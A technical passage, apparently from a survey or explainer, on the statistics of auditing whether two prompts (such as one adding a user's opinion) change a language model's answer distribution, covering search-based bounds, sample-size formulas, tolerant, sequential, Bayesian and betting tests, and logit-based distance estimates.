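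The upper limit can be slightly loose when the search covers one prompt better than the other. If the first prompt's yes/no split is known to be exactly 0.70/0.30 and the second prompt's has lower bounds of 0.65 and 0.28, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.07. But the second prompt's probability of yes must be between 0.65 and 0.72, so the distance is at most 0.05. Comparing the ranges directly like this is easy with two answers.

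Certifying a ratio bound takes far more exploration, because the unexplored mass has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest answer. Suppose a dangerous recommendation has a lower bound of 0.0001 under both prompts. If the unexplored mass is also 0.0001, the auditor can guarantee that the recommendation's two probabilities differ by at most a factor of 2. If it is 0.2, they could differ by a factor of about 2,000.

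### What other searches guarantee

Model checkers for temporal logics can work on a reduced version of the tree. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep the likeliest tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, with a cap of k tokens. All other tokens lead to a dead-end state. The model checker's result is exact for this reduced process, but the probability it gives for eventually reaching some kind of text is only a lower bound on the full model's probability. With α = 0.8, up to 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the probability can end up in dead ends after five generated tokens, or more if the cap is reached before the kept tokens add up to α.

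Gross and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a prompt-pair test. They replaced "player" in "The player won because" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", and computed the probability that the next three tokens would lean male. The probability was noticeably higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". But with α = 0.95, dead ends could hold 14% of the probability, or more where the cap of nine tokens applied. A difference smaller than that might not exist in the full model. The method is also slow. One five-token check on Mistral-7B produced about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours.

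A later tool from the same three researchers, described in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026), also gives an upper bound. It discards tokens with a conditional probability below 0.5% and stops at 20 tokens, but adds the discarded probability back when computing the upper bound. The researchers tested it on a four-layer model that plans manufacturing steps and has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, and on an 87-million-parameter model that writes chemical formulas and has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens.

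The unexplored mass depended heavily on how well the manufacturing model had been trained. It averaged 2.6% for the version trained on 70% of the data, 5.1% for the 30% version and 86% for the 1% version. Further searching brought limited gains. In a separate test of the best version, lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% reduced the unexplored mass only from 2.5% to 1.9%, and lowering it further barely helped because the model spread the remaining mass over a great many unlikely texts. In a sample of 50 inputs, five rounds of re-expanding the largest discarded branches cut the median unexplored mass from 4.8% to 3.5% for the 30% version, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the 1% version.

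In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for rare harmful replies. They compare a model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, then give priority to branches that are both probable and similar to the harmful ones. This affects only the order of the search, so the total probability of the harmful replies it finds is still a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling and holds with 95% confidence.

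Each test allowed replies of up to 128 tokens and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful replies. The search usually found some, but its lower bounds on their probability never exceeded about one in a million, while the upper bounds from sampling ranged from 0.04 to 0.28. Such a search can prove that a rare answer is possible, but not that two answer distributions are close.

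| Work | What is certain for the full model | Models tested | Longest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | lower and upper bound | five open models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | 32 tokens |
| Gross and colleagues | lower bound on eventually reaching a kind of text | BERT and several open models, mostly 2 to 7 billion parameters | 10 tokens |
| Spieker and colleagues | lower and upper bound | two small GPT-2 models | 20 tokens |
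| Nazeri and colleagues | lower bound only | Llama and Phi-4 models | 128 tokens |

### Long replies and high temperatures

A search that keeps a share s of the probability at each step covers sⁿ of the total after n tokens. To leave at most 5% unexplored, it has to keep 99.84% per step for a 32-token reply and 99.99% for a 500-token reply. Gross and colleagues found that the three most likely tokens in Gemma models hold a little over 90% of the probability on average. At exactly 90% per step, a search that kept only those three would cover about 35% of the total after ten tokens.

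High temperatures make this worse because they spread probability over more branches. Spieker and colleagues measured the share of inputs for which they could prove that the manufacturing model orders its steps correctly with probability at least 0.9. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, the share was at least 97% at temperatures up to 1.0 and dropped sharply at 1.3. The bounds treat unexplored plans as failures, so the drop doesn't show that the plans became worse.

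Low temperatures and top-k sampling have the opposite effect. If the deployed system uses top-k with k = 20, every token outside the top 20 has probability zero and doesn't count as unexplored. The auditor then has to search that system's distribution, because a bound computed at temperature 1 without top-k doesn't apply to it.

Some answer maps allow the search to stop early. If a map reads only the first word, the search can stop after "Yes" because every continuation maps to the same answer. Wadhwa and colleagues use the same idea for toxicity, counting a reply as toxic once any beginning of it is toxic. But a first-word map would count "Yes, in theory, but I would advise against it" as a yes. Asking for a one-word answer in both prompts avoids this problem but changes the question being tested.

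Exploring the output tree is usually impractical for models that reason at length before answering. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sample the reasoning and then compute bounds for the answer that follows each sample. To compare two prompts, an auditor could average these bounds over many samples, but the averages would have sampling error. Reading the reasoning alone can miss a risk of failure in the final answer. In Wadhwa and colleagues' code-writing test, some samples of reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check. After 22% of these samples for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still provably had a more than 10% chance of failing the check.

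Even a complete search gives guarantees only about the probabilities that the auditor's own machine computed. Rounding on another server can shift these probabilities slightly, as it does at temperature zero.

The guarantee also covers only the pairs the auditor examined. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a whole source of prompts by drawing prompts at random and computing a confidence interval for the share with a given verdict. The same method works for pairs. If 299 randomly drawn pairs all receive certified distances within the tolerance, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of pairs from that source are within it. Any pair the search leaves undecided must count as a failure.

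### Replacing the tree with a small automaton

The tree grows so quickly because every prefix is a separate state. A *weighted automaton* has a fixed number of states and a weight for moving between any two of them on each token. To get the weight of a text, we multiply the weights along each path that can produce it and add up the results. If a small automaton reproduced a language model's probabilities, an auditor could analyse the automaton instead of the tree.

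Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a way to construct such an automaton. They first rewrite an attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens, as a network that reads the text one token at a time. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and fill each cell with the network's output for the combined text. If a few rows determine all the others, a small automaton can reproduce the table. If this is only approximately true, they can bound the automaton's error.

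The construction covers a single attention layer, and most language models have dozens. With Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643 tokens and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens, the table also has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table grows exponentially and have not tested the method on a real model.

Comparing two automata can also be hard. Taolue Chen and Stefan Kiefer proved in 2014 that it is NP-hard to decide whether the total variation distance between two labelled Markov chains exceeds a given threshold. An observer sees a chain's labels but not its states, so many paths can produce the same text. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether the distance is exactly 1 and a way to approximate the distance to any precision. An answer map with a short list of answers avoids the difficulty if a small automaton can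 apply it, because a program can then compute the probability of each answer under both automata and compare the results.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose an *identity tester*, which uses samples from an unknown text distribution to check whether it matches a known automaton. It is meant to accept if the distance between them is below ε and reject if it is above ε. Their distance omits the factor of ½, so it is twice the total variation distance. The tester rejects if more than a fraction ε/3 of the samples are longer than a certain length. Otherwise it discards those samples and runs a standard test on the rest. The number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts up to that length.

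Their proof sketch doesn't establish this guarantee. The standard test is guaranteed to accept only when the distance is below ε/3, and to reject only when it is above ε. If the distributions differ only on short texts, by 0.6ε in total, the tester should accept, but the standard test may return either verdict. No finite number of samples can satisfy the guarantee as stated, because it leaves no indifference region around ε, and distributions just above and just below ε can be arbitrarily hard to tell apart.

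## The cost of sampling when answers fall into a fixed list

Exploring the output tree requires the model's probabilities and rarely works beyond a few dozen tokens. An auditor who can only sample replies can instead apply the answer map to each one and count how often each answer occurs. The number of replies needed doesn't depend on their length, but the conclusion holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

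### Yes or no

Suppose every reply is a yes or a no. The auditor draws n independent replies to each prompt and computes the difference between the two shares of yes. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 2n replies, limits the chance that this difference is off by t or more:

Pr(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of a larger error, gives the number of replies per prompt:

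n = ln(2/δ) / t²

At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(2/δ) is about 5.3. An error of at most 0.05 then requires about 2,100 replies per prompt, and an error of at most 0.01 requires about 53,000, or 25 times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any probabilities and any n, so it often gives a larger sample size than necessary. With the usual normal approximation, keeping the error to 0.05 takes about 1,200 replies per prompt when the probabilities of yes are 0.70 and 0.60, and about 460 when they are 0.95 and 0.85. The approximation is unreliable for very rare answers. Using the same random numbers for both prompts can further reduce the number of replies needed.

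### Why a test for equality is not enough

A standard significance test rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal if the observed difference would be unlikely under that hypothesis. Failing to reject it doesn't show that the distributions are close, because the auditor may have too little data.

Suppose adding the user's opinion to a prompt lowers the probability of yes from 0.70 to 0.60, and the auditor draws 100 replies to each version. A test at the 5% level fails to detect the change about 68% of the time. If the auditor treats "no significant difference" as a pass, drawing fewer replies makes a pass more likely. With 100,000 replies per version, the same test almost always detects a change from 0.70 to 0.69, even though that change is within a tolerance of 0.05.

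A *tolerant test* is more useful here than an equality test. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) defines it as a test that decides whether a distribution is within a distance η of having some property or at least a larger distance ε from having it. An equality test is the special case η = 0. The test may return either verdict in the *indifference region* between η and ε. Without this region, no finite number of replies would be enough.

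For yes-or-no answers, the auditor can pass a pair if the observed change is below the midpoint of the indifference region. Errors then have to be smaller than t in the formula above, which is half the region's width. The table assumes 99% confidence.

| Should pass if the change is at most | Should fail if the change is at least | Replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 8,500 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 34,000 |
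| 0.04 | 0.06 | 53,000 |

The position of the region determines what a verdict means. In the first two rows, a pass is evidence that the change is below 0.05, but in the last row, a pair with a change of 0.055 may pass.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A fixed sample size wastes replies on easy cases. Wang and colleagues check HyperPCTL* formulas with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which updates a running total after every sample and stops once the total is large enough.

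Suppose the probability of yes must exceed 0.65, with an indifference region from 0.60 to 0.70. The test compares the two edges of the region. Each yes is more likely under 0.70, so it adds ln(0.70/0.60) ≈ 0.154 to a running total. Each no subtracts ln(0.40/0.30) ≈ 0.288. For error rates of 1% in both directions, the test stops when the total reaches 4.6 or −4.6, since ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6.

This test takes about 210 replies on average if the true probability is 0.70, and about 42 if it is 0.90. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 490 in both cases. If the true probability is exactly 0.65, the total has almost no trend, so it takes about 480 replies to reach one of the limits, and the two verdicts are about equally likely.

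A prompt pair has two unknown probabilities, p and q, so every possible model corresponds to a point in a square. The models within a tolerance of 0.05 form a diagonal strip where |p − q| ≤ 0.05. Wang and colleagues extend the indifference region to such cases. They place a slightly smaller set inside the acceptable one, for example |p − q| ≤ 0.04, and a slightly larger set around it, for example |p − q| ≤ 0.06. The points between these two sets form the indifference region. The test then repeats these steps:

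1. Draw one more reply to each prompt and update the observed shares of yes.
2. If the observed point is in the smaller set, find the point outside the larger set that best explains the data.
3. Find the point in the smaller set that is hardest to distinguish from that rival, as measured by KL divergence.
4. Compare how well the two points explain the data. Pass the model if the log-likelihood ratio exceeds the limit.

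If the observed point is outside the larger set, the test does the same with the roles reversed. If it is in the indifference region, the test keeps sampling.

The savings depend on how far the true difference is from the tolerance. The table gives rough averages from a normal approximation, assuming probabilities of yes near 0.70, an indifference region from 0.04 to 0.06 and error rates of 1%. A fixed-size test needs about 23,000 replies per prompt in every row.

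| True change in the probability of yes | Replies per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 |
| 0.04 | 9,500 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 |

Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials of each setting in their four case studies, with target error rates of 1% and two sizes of indifference region.

| System | Average samples, region size 0.01 | Average samples, region size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption timing | 370 to 610 | 2,200 to 6,200 |
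| Parallel threads | 650 to 770 | 6,600 to 7,600 |
| Anonymous payment protocol | 280 to 1,100 | not reported |
| Processor cache | 110 to 1,200 | 1,000 to 11,000 |

No setting took more than 30 seconds on average. The size of the system hardly mattered. The largest thread example has at least 100! (about 10¹⁵⁸) states and took no more samples than the one with 20 threads.

Shrinking the indifference region tenfold usually multiplied the number of samples by about ten, whereas the Hoeffding formula would multiply it by 100. The increase was smaller because the sequential test's running total grows at a rate proportional to the region's width times the distance between the true value and the threshold, and in these systems that distance stayed the same. For a model at the edge of the region, the distance shrinks along with the width, so the number of samples grows a hundredfold.

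The proof of the error rates has a gap. It shows that the expected log-likelihood ratio is larger for other acceptable models than for the chosen one, but this doesn't imply, as the proof assumes, that the chance of exceeding the limit is also larger. The proof also treats the two comparison points as fixed, although the algorithm chooses them again after every sample. The experiments are reassuring. In 100 trials per setting, 30 of the 32 settings had no wrong verdicts, and the other two had one and two. But 100 trials without an error only show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%.

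### The Bayesian variant

Das and Prabhakar replace the likelihood ratio of two points with an average over all possible models. They assign a prior distribution to the unknown probabilities and compute the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data if the requirement holds divided by its probability if the requirement fails. The test accepts the requirement if the factor is at least 1/β and rejects it if the factor is at most α, where β is the permitted rate of wrong acceptance and α is the permitted rate of wrong rejection. Otherwise it doubles the sample size and repeats.

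They tested the Bayesian method on two robots walking randomly on a grid, with the requirement that the probability of a collision be at most 0.5. In clear cases it needed far fewer samples than their own version of the sequential test. On a 6 × 6 grid with eight steps and 1% error rates, it averaged 33 samples, compared with 348 for the sequential test. In the hardest case, a 4 × 4 grid, it took about 3,800 samples and the sequential test took 3,600. Changing the prior changed the average number of samples by at most a factor of about two.

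In several settings the robots could not collide, and the sequential test had not finished after 30 minutes. Das and Prabhakar present this as a weakness of such tests, but it seems to come from treating 0, the lowest possible probability, as a boundary that needs its own indifference region. A simple comparison of 0.49 with 0.51 would finish after 115 samples without a collision.

The Bayesian test doesn't require an indifference region for formulas like the prompt-pair tolerance. However, its error rates are averages over the prior, so they can obscure a much higher error rate near the tolerance. For a model just outside it, the verdict could be wrong almost half the time. The accompanying software also handles only requirements that limit each probability separately. A limit on p − q would need a different calculation of the Bayes factor, though this is easy to compute numerically with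 two probabilities.

### Longer lists of answers

With k possible answers, the natural estimate of total variation replaces each answer's probability with the share of replies that gave that answer. This *plug-in* estimate is too high on average, because the formula takes absolute values, which prevent chance differences between the shares from cancelling.

Suppose both prompts make 100 answers equally likely, and the auditor draws 1,000 replies to each. Every answer appears about 10 times per prompt. The two counts for an answer typically differ by 3.5, so the estimated distance is about ½ × 100 × 3.5/1,000 ≈ 0.18, although the true distance is zero. For k equally likely answers, the average estimate in this situation is about

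√((k − 1) / (πn))

Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 12,600 replies per prompt, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 315,000.

Subtracting 0.18 from the estimate doesn't solve the problem. If the second prompt makes half of the answers 20% likelier and the other half 20% less likely, the true distance is 0.10, but the average estimate is only about 0.195. That is about 0.015 above 0.18, a difference largely hidden by chance variation of about 0.013.

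The bias does have a safe direction. On average, the plug-in estimate is never below the true distance, and changing a single reply moves it by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such quantities, then gives with confidence 1 − δ

TV ≤ plug-in estimate + √(ln(1/δ) / n)

The added margin is the same for every list length, but a long list inflates the estimate itself, which makes a small distance harder to certify.

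*Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) shows that better estimates of the individual probabilities don't remove the difficulty, because any plug-in method has a worst-case squared error of order k/n even if the auditor knows one distribution exactly. To reach the best possible rate, an estimator has to use both distributions together and treat answers specially when their probabilities are nearly equal under the two distributions.

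### Testing for equality is cheaper than estimating a distance

An equality test can avoid the bias. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, count how often each answer a appears for the two prompts, as Xₐ and Yₐ, and compute

Z = Σₐ ((Xₐ − Yₐ)² − Xₐ − Yₐ) / (Xₐ + Yₐ)

The subtraction removes the squared difference expected from chance alone, so Z averages zero when the distributions are equal. In the example with 100 answers and 4,000 replies per prompt, Z then has a standard deviation of about 14. If the distributions are 0.10 apart because half of the answers are 20% more likely in one than in the other and half are 20% less likely, Z averages about 80, so the test detects the change easily.

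Chan and colleagues prove that telling equal distributions from ones at least ε apart takes a number of samples proportional to

max( k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3), k^(1/2) / ε² )

and that no test can do better than this up to a constant factor. Their ε is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. Their guarantee is a correct verdict with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the test and taking the majority verdict makes errors much rarer.

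Estimating the distance to within ε takes more samples, a number that grows as k/(ε² log k). The table compares these rates with the number of samples needed to learn both distributions, which is proportional to k/ε². It sets ε to 0.1, or 0.05 in total variation. Because it leaves out the unknown constant factors, it shows how the number of samples grows but can't be used to decide how many replies to collect.

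| Possible answers | Testing equality | Estimating the distance | Learning both distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 220,000 | 7.2 million | 100 million |

The gap exists because an equality test only has to detect a difference, while a tolerant test must also measure its size, which Z doesn't do. Suppose 100 answers are equally likely under the first prompt, and the second prompt doubles the probability of two of them and never produces two others. The total variation distance is only 0.02, but with 4,000 replies per prompt Z averages about 104. This is higher than the average of 80 for the distance of 0.10 above, so no threshold on Z could pass the smaller change and fail the larger one.

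*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) shows how the number of samples needed rises as the permitted distance ε₁ approaches the distance ε₂ that the test must detect. Its lower bound includes terms proportional to (k/log k) × (ε₁/ε₂²) and (k/log k) × (ε₁/ε₂²)². With ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.1 and constants left out, these terms add up to about 650 samples for 100 answers, fewer than the 1,000 for testing equality. For 10,000 answers, they add up to about 33,000, compared with 10,000 for testing equality. An answer map with a short list therefore avoids most of the extra samples that tolerance requires.

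### Betting against invariance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a tolerant test designed to compare two language models. An approved model and a possibly altered one receive the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each reply between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The test's hypothesis is that the two distributions of scores are within a tolerance ε of each other.

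The test accumulates evidence as winnings from bets against this hypothesis. It starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier batches, assigns a number to each score and tries to give higher numbers to the approved model. For each new pair of scores b and b′, the test multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Because φ depends only on earlier data, each bet is fixed before the scores that settle it arrive. If the distributions are within ε, the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most ε. The expected factor is then at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary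 significance test would produce too many false alarms.

Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero. They removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and saved ten altered versions of each. For the Llama versions closest to the original, the test detected almost 80% of the changes within 2,000 samples. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When they compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

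They then trained Llama 3 on five unrelated groups of tasks and tested whether its toxicity had changed. They set the tolerance to the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings, about 0.0038. The test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 samples. The detection rate fell at higher tolerances. For one version, the test still raised 3 alarms in 24 runs at two tolerances that should have allowed the change. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so this may be chance.

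In a translation experiment that comes closer to a prompt pair, Richter and colleagues measured a distance of 0.0072 between Llama 3's translation scores with plain prompts and with prompts that included examples. They then used this distance as the tolerance for comparing Llama 3 with another model, Aya-23-8B. The test detected a difference above this tolerance in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

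To test a prompt pair, an auditor can replace the two models with the two prompts. Each pair needs its own test, because pooling many pairs into one stream would let opposite changes cancel. The test's distance is smaller than the total variation distance because the test restricts φ further. If φ could be any function with values between −½ and ½, the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) would equal the total variation distance. A rejection therefore implies that total variation exceeds ε, but failing to reject doesn't certify anything.

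Dividing by e^ε can also prevent the test from detecting real violations. If the probability of yes falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the best possible φ raises the logarithm of the wealth by only 0.011 per pair of replies. With ε = 0.05, the division subtracts 0.05 per pair, so the wealth shrinks even though the change is twice the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every violation, but they assume that the wealth tends to grow, which no φ can achieve here. For yes-or-no answers near an even split, the probability would have to change by about 0.23 for the wealth to grow at this ε.

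A different bet avoids this problem:

1 + λ(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε)

Here φ is ½ for yes and −½ for no, and λ is a small stake the auditor chooses in advance. The expected factor is still at most 1 if the probability of yes drops by at most ε. With λ = 0.11, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,100 replies per prompt in the same example. The auditor can also bet against the hypothesis that the change is at least ε, and winning that bet is evidence that the pair is within the tolerance.

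Two later tests address related questions but don't include a tolerance. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets the temperature to its minimum, so the model chooses only among tokens tied for the highest probability. The test signals a change when one model produces a token that the other never does. *CITE* (2026) lets an auditor stop at any time and certify that a given answer is the model's most frequent one, even if the list of answers is unknown and infinite. An auditor who ran it on both prompts would learn only whether the two prompts have the same most frequent answer. Price and colleagues describe other tests of whether a provider is serving the model it claims to. One of these, which also tests for equality, later proved less effective at detecting subtle substitutions such as lower numerical precision.

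### A budget for 200 prompt pairs

Suppose an auditor tests 200 prompt pairs with yes-or-no answers and a tolerance of 0.05. If the user's opinion has no effect on any pair and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 200 tests below 1%, each test is allowed an error rate of 0.01/200 = 0.00005. The sample size depends on the logarithm of the error rate. In the Hoeffding formula, ln(2/δ) rises from 5.3 to 10.6, so 200 tests need only twice as many replies per prompt as one. For equality tests on longer lists, *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives a test whose sample size grows even more slowly, because the terms that depend on k increase only with the square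 root or cube root of the logarithm.

False passes don't need the correction if the auditor claims only that all 200 pairs are within the tolerance. That claim is wrong if even one pair exceeds the tolerance, but the audit then passes by mistake only if that pair passes, which has a probability of at most 1%. False passes also need the correction if the auditor publishes a separate verdict for each pair and wants all of them to be correct.

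For the single claim about all pairs, the auditor can pass each pair whose observed change is below about 0.03. This gives a pair with no effect a margin of 0.03 against a false alarm, and a pair that violates the tolerance a margin of 0.02 against a false pass. Combining the two error limits gives

n = (√ln(2/0.00005) + √ln(1/0.01))² / 0.05² ≈ 11,700 replies per prompt

or 4.7 million replies for all 400 prompts. For longer lists, McDiarmid's inequality gives a similar formula that includes the bias of the plug-in estimate. The table assumes equally likely answers, for which this bias is largest.

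| Possible answers | Replies per prompt | Replies for 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,700 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 14,800 | 5.9 million |
| 10 | 19,500 | 7.8 million |
| 100 | 47,600 | 19 million |

If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each yes or no, 4.7 million replies come to about 2.3 billion generated tokens. The figure of 4.7 million replies applies only if the good pairs have no effect at all. If pairs with a true change of up to 0.02 must also pass, the gap between good and bad pairs narrows from 0.05 to 0.03, and the number of yes-or-no replies needed rises to 13 million.

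Betting can reduce the number of replies needed. The auditor runs two bets on each pair, one against a rise of 0.05 or more in the probability of yes and one against a fall of 0.05 or more, and passes the pair when both have reached a wealth of 100. If the probability of yes is 0.70 under both prompts, passing the pair takes roughly 2,400 replies per prompt, or about 1 million replies in total for 200 such pairs. A separate bet against the hypothesis that the pair is within the 0.05 tolerance can identify failures. Confirming a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 takes about 3,800 replies per prompt after the correction for 200 tests.

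Pairs close to the tolerance still require many replies. A true change of 0.045 would take about 150,000 replies per prompt to certify, so the auditor should set a maximum number of replies in advance and report any pair that reaches it as undecided.

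## The cost of comparing distributions over whole texts

An auditor who wants to detect any change, including changes in tone or reasoning that an answer map would hide, has to compare the distributions over whole texts. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so nobody can draw enough replies to estimate how often each possible text occurs. A practical method has to get more information from each query or compare only some features of the texts.

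### Waiting for a repeat

Suppose one prompt makes all 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits equally likely, while a second produces only a randomly chosen half of them, each with twice the probability. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½, but a few strings from either prompt look like random digits. The only evidence of a difference is that strings repeat twice as often with the second prompt. Repeats become likely after about 2^(n/2) draws, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

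Price and colleagues cite the general result that, even if the auditor knows one distribution exactly, testing whether another equals it takes at least about 2^(n/2) independent samples in the worst case. For 100 digits, that is about 10¹⁵ samples. If both distributions are unknown, applying the rate for equality tests on a fixed list to 2ⁿ possible answers gives about 2^(2n/3) samples, or 10²⁰ for 100 digits.

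Real language models put most of their probability on far fewer texts, and the replies to two prompts may differ in something as simple as the first word. But an auditor who sees only complete replies can't assume either.

### Queries after a chosen prefix

Price and colleagues avoid the exponential cost by letting the auditor choose any prefix and query the model about the next token. The auditor can then study one step at a time instead of waiting for a whole text to repeat. The number of queries depends on what the model returns:

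| Each query returns | Sufficient queries | Proven minimum | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sampled token | n²K/ε² | nK/ε² | 2 billion |
| probabilities with relative error σ | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | (n + nσ²)/ε² | 236,000 |
| exact probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 200,000 |

In these formulas, n is the length of the text in tokens, K is the largest number of tokens possible at any step, and ε is the permitted error in the estimated total variation distance. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the guarantee holds with 90% probability. The example uses the sufficient number with n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.019.

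The best earlier general method for sampled tokens needed about n³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the size of the whole vocabulary. In the same example, that is 6 × 10¹⁹ queries for Qwen's vocabulary. Replacing m with K reduces the number of queries because top-k sampling keeps K small. K is slightly larger than k because rounding occasionally moves a token in or out of the top k. In tests of five Qwen models, the difference was no more than about 10% on average.

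With exact probabilities, no algorithm can improve on n/ε² queries by more than a constant factor. Price and colleagues prove this by constructing many blocks of texts. In each block, the two distributions either agree or differ only at the end of a hidden path. Finding the path takes about n queries and reveals the equivalent of one coin toss, and estimating the coin's bias to within ε takes about 1/ε² tosses. For sampled tokens, the upper and lower limits still differ by a factor of about n, so a method that needs far fewer queries may exist.

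These methods require a service that will continue a partial reply supplied by the auditor. If the service returns only complete replies to complete prompts, the auditor faces the exponential case again.

### Estimating the distance from logits

With logit access, an auditor can compute the exact probability of any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Let P and Q be the distributions over whole texts. The estimator then works as follows:

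1. Set the number of texts to N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable chance of an error larger than ε.
2. Draw N texts from P.
3. For each text X, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under P, and do the same under Q.
4. Subtract the first sum from the second and exponentiate to get the ratio Q(X)/P(X). Then compute R = max(0, 1 − Q(X)/P(X)).
5. Average R over all N texts.

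A text that is at least as likely under Q as under P contributes 0. A text that is half as likely under Q contributes ½, and one that Q can't produce contributes 1.

The average of R is an unbiased estimate of the distance because

E[R] = Σₓ P(x) max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) = Σₓ max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) = TV(P, Q)

The last step holds because the sum covers exactly the texts that are likelier under P.

The toy chain for the four-day week question has only four possible texts:

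| Text | P, neutral prompt | Q, prompt with an opinion | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| "No" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Well, yes" | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Well, no" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

The average of R is 0.55 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.20, which is the distance between the text distributions. The distance between the answer distributions is only 0.10.

Since R is always between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the value of N in step 1. For ε = 0.05, the auditor needs 600 texts at 90% confidence or 1,060 at 99%. Neither the length of the texts nor the size of the vocabulary affects this number, though longer texts take more work to generate and score. At 500 tokens per text, the auditor has to generate 530,000 tokens for 1,060 texts and then score them under Q.

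### One model with two prompts

Price and colleagues developed the method to compare two programs that run the same model. It also works for one model with two prompts, because the proof holds for any two distributions over texts. The auditor generates a reply to the neutral prompt, then reads the probability of each token in that reply after the neutral prompt and after the prompt with the user's opinion. The marker that ends a reply counts as a token, so replies can have different lengths.

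Comparing distributions over whole texts with the logit estimator can take fewer replies than testing a yes-or-no answer by sampling. To pass pairs of prompts with a distance of at most 0.04 and fail those with a distance of at least 0.06, the auditor must estimate the distance to within 0.01. At 99% confidence, the logit estimator needs about 26,500 replies to one prompt, while counting yes and no answers takes 53,000 replies to each of the two prompts. A pair that passes on whole texts also passes for every possible answer map.

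Few pairs with long replies will pass, however, and a failure doesn't reveal whether the answers changed. But an auditor can use the same two scores to estimate the change in a single answer. For a reply x to either prompt, let

w(x) = (P(x) − Q(x)) / (P(x) + Q(x))

The change in the probability of yes is then

P(yes) − Q(yes) = E_P[w(X) if yes, else 0] + E_Q[w(X) if yes, else 0]

This follows from multiplying w(x) by P(x) + Q(x) and summing over all yes texts. In the toy chain, drawing one reply from each prompt gives an estimate with variance 0.025, while the difference between two plain counts has variance 0.45, so the formula needs one eighteenth as many replies for the same precision. If a reader could tell almost perfectly from each text which prompt produced it, w would be close to 1 for replies to the first prompt and −1 for replies to the second, and the formula would become ordinary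 counting. The reduction in replies is therefore largest for short replies and small changes.

### When the probabilities are noisy

A server can return different probabilities for the same text depending on its other traffic. The resulting errors build up over a text and don't cancel in the estimator. Even if P and Q are identical, the noisy ratio falls below 1 about half the time, which makes R positive. For example, if every token probability has an independent relative error of 0.019, scoring each 500-token text once would make two identical distributions appear roughly 0.17 apart.

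With r queries at every position, the squared error in a text's score is proportional to nσ²/r. Reducing it to ε² takes about nσ²/ε² queries per position, so scoring 1/ε² texts of length n this accurately requires about n²σ²/ε⁴ queries in total.

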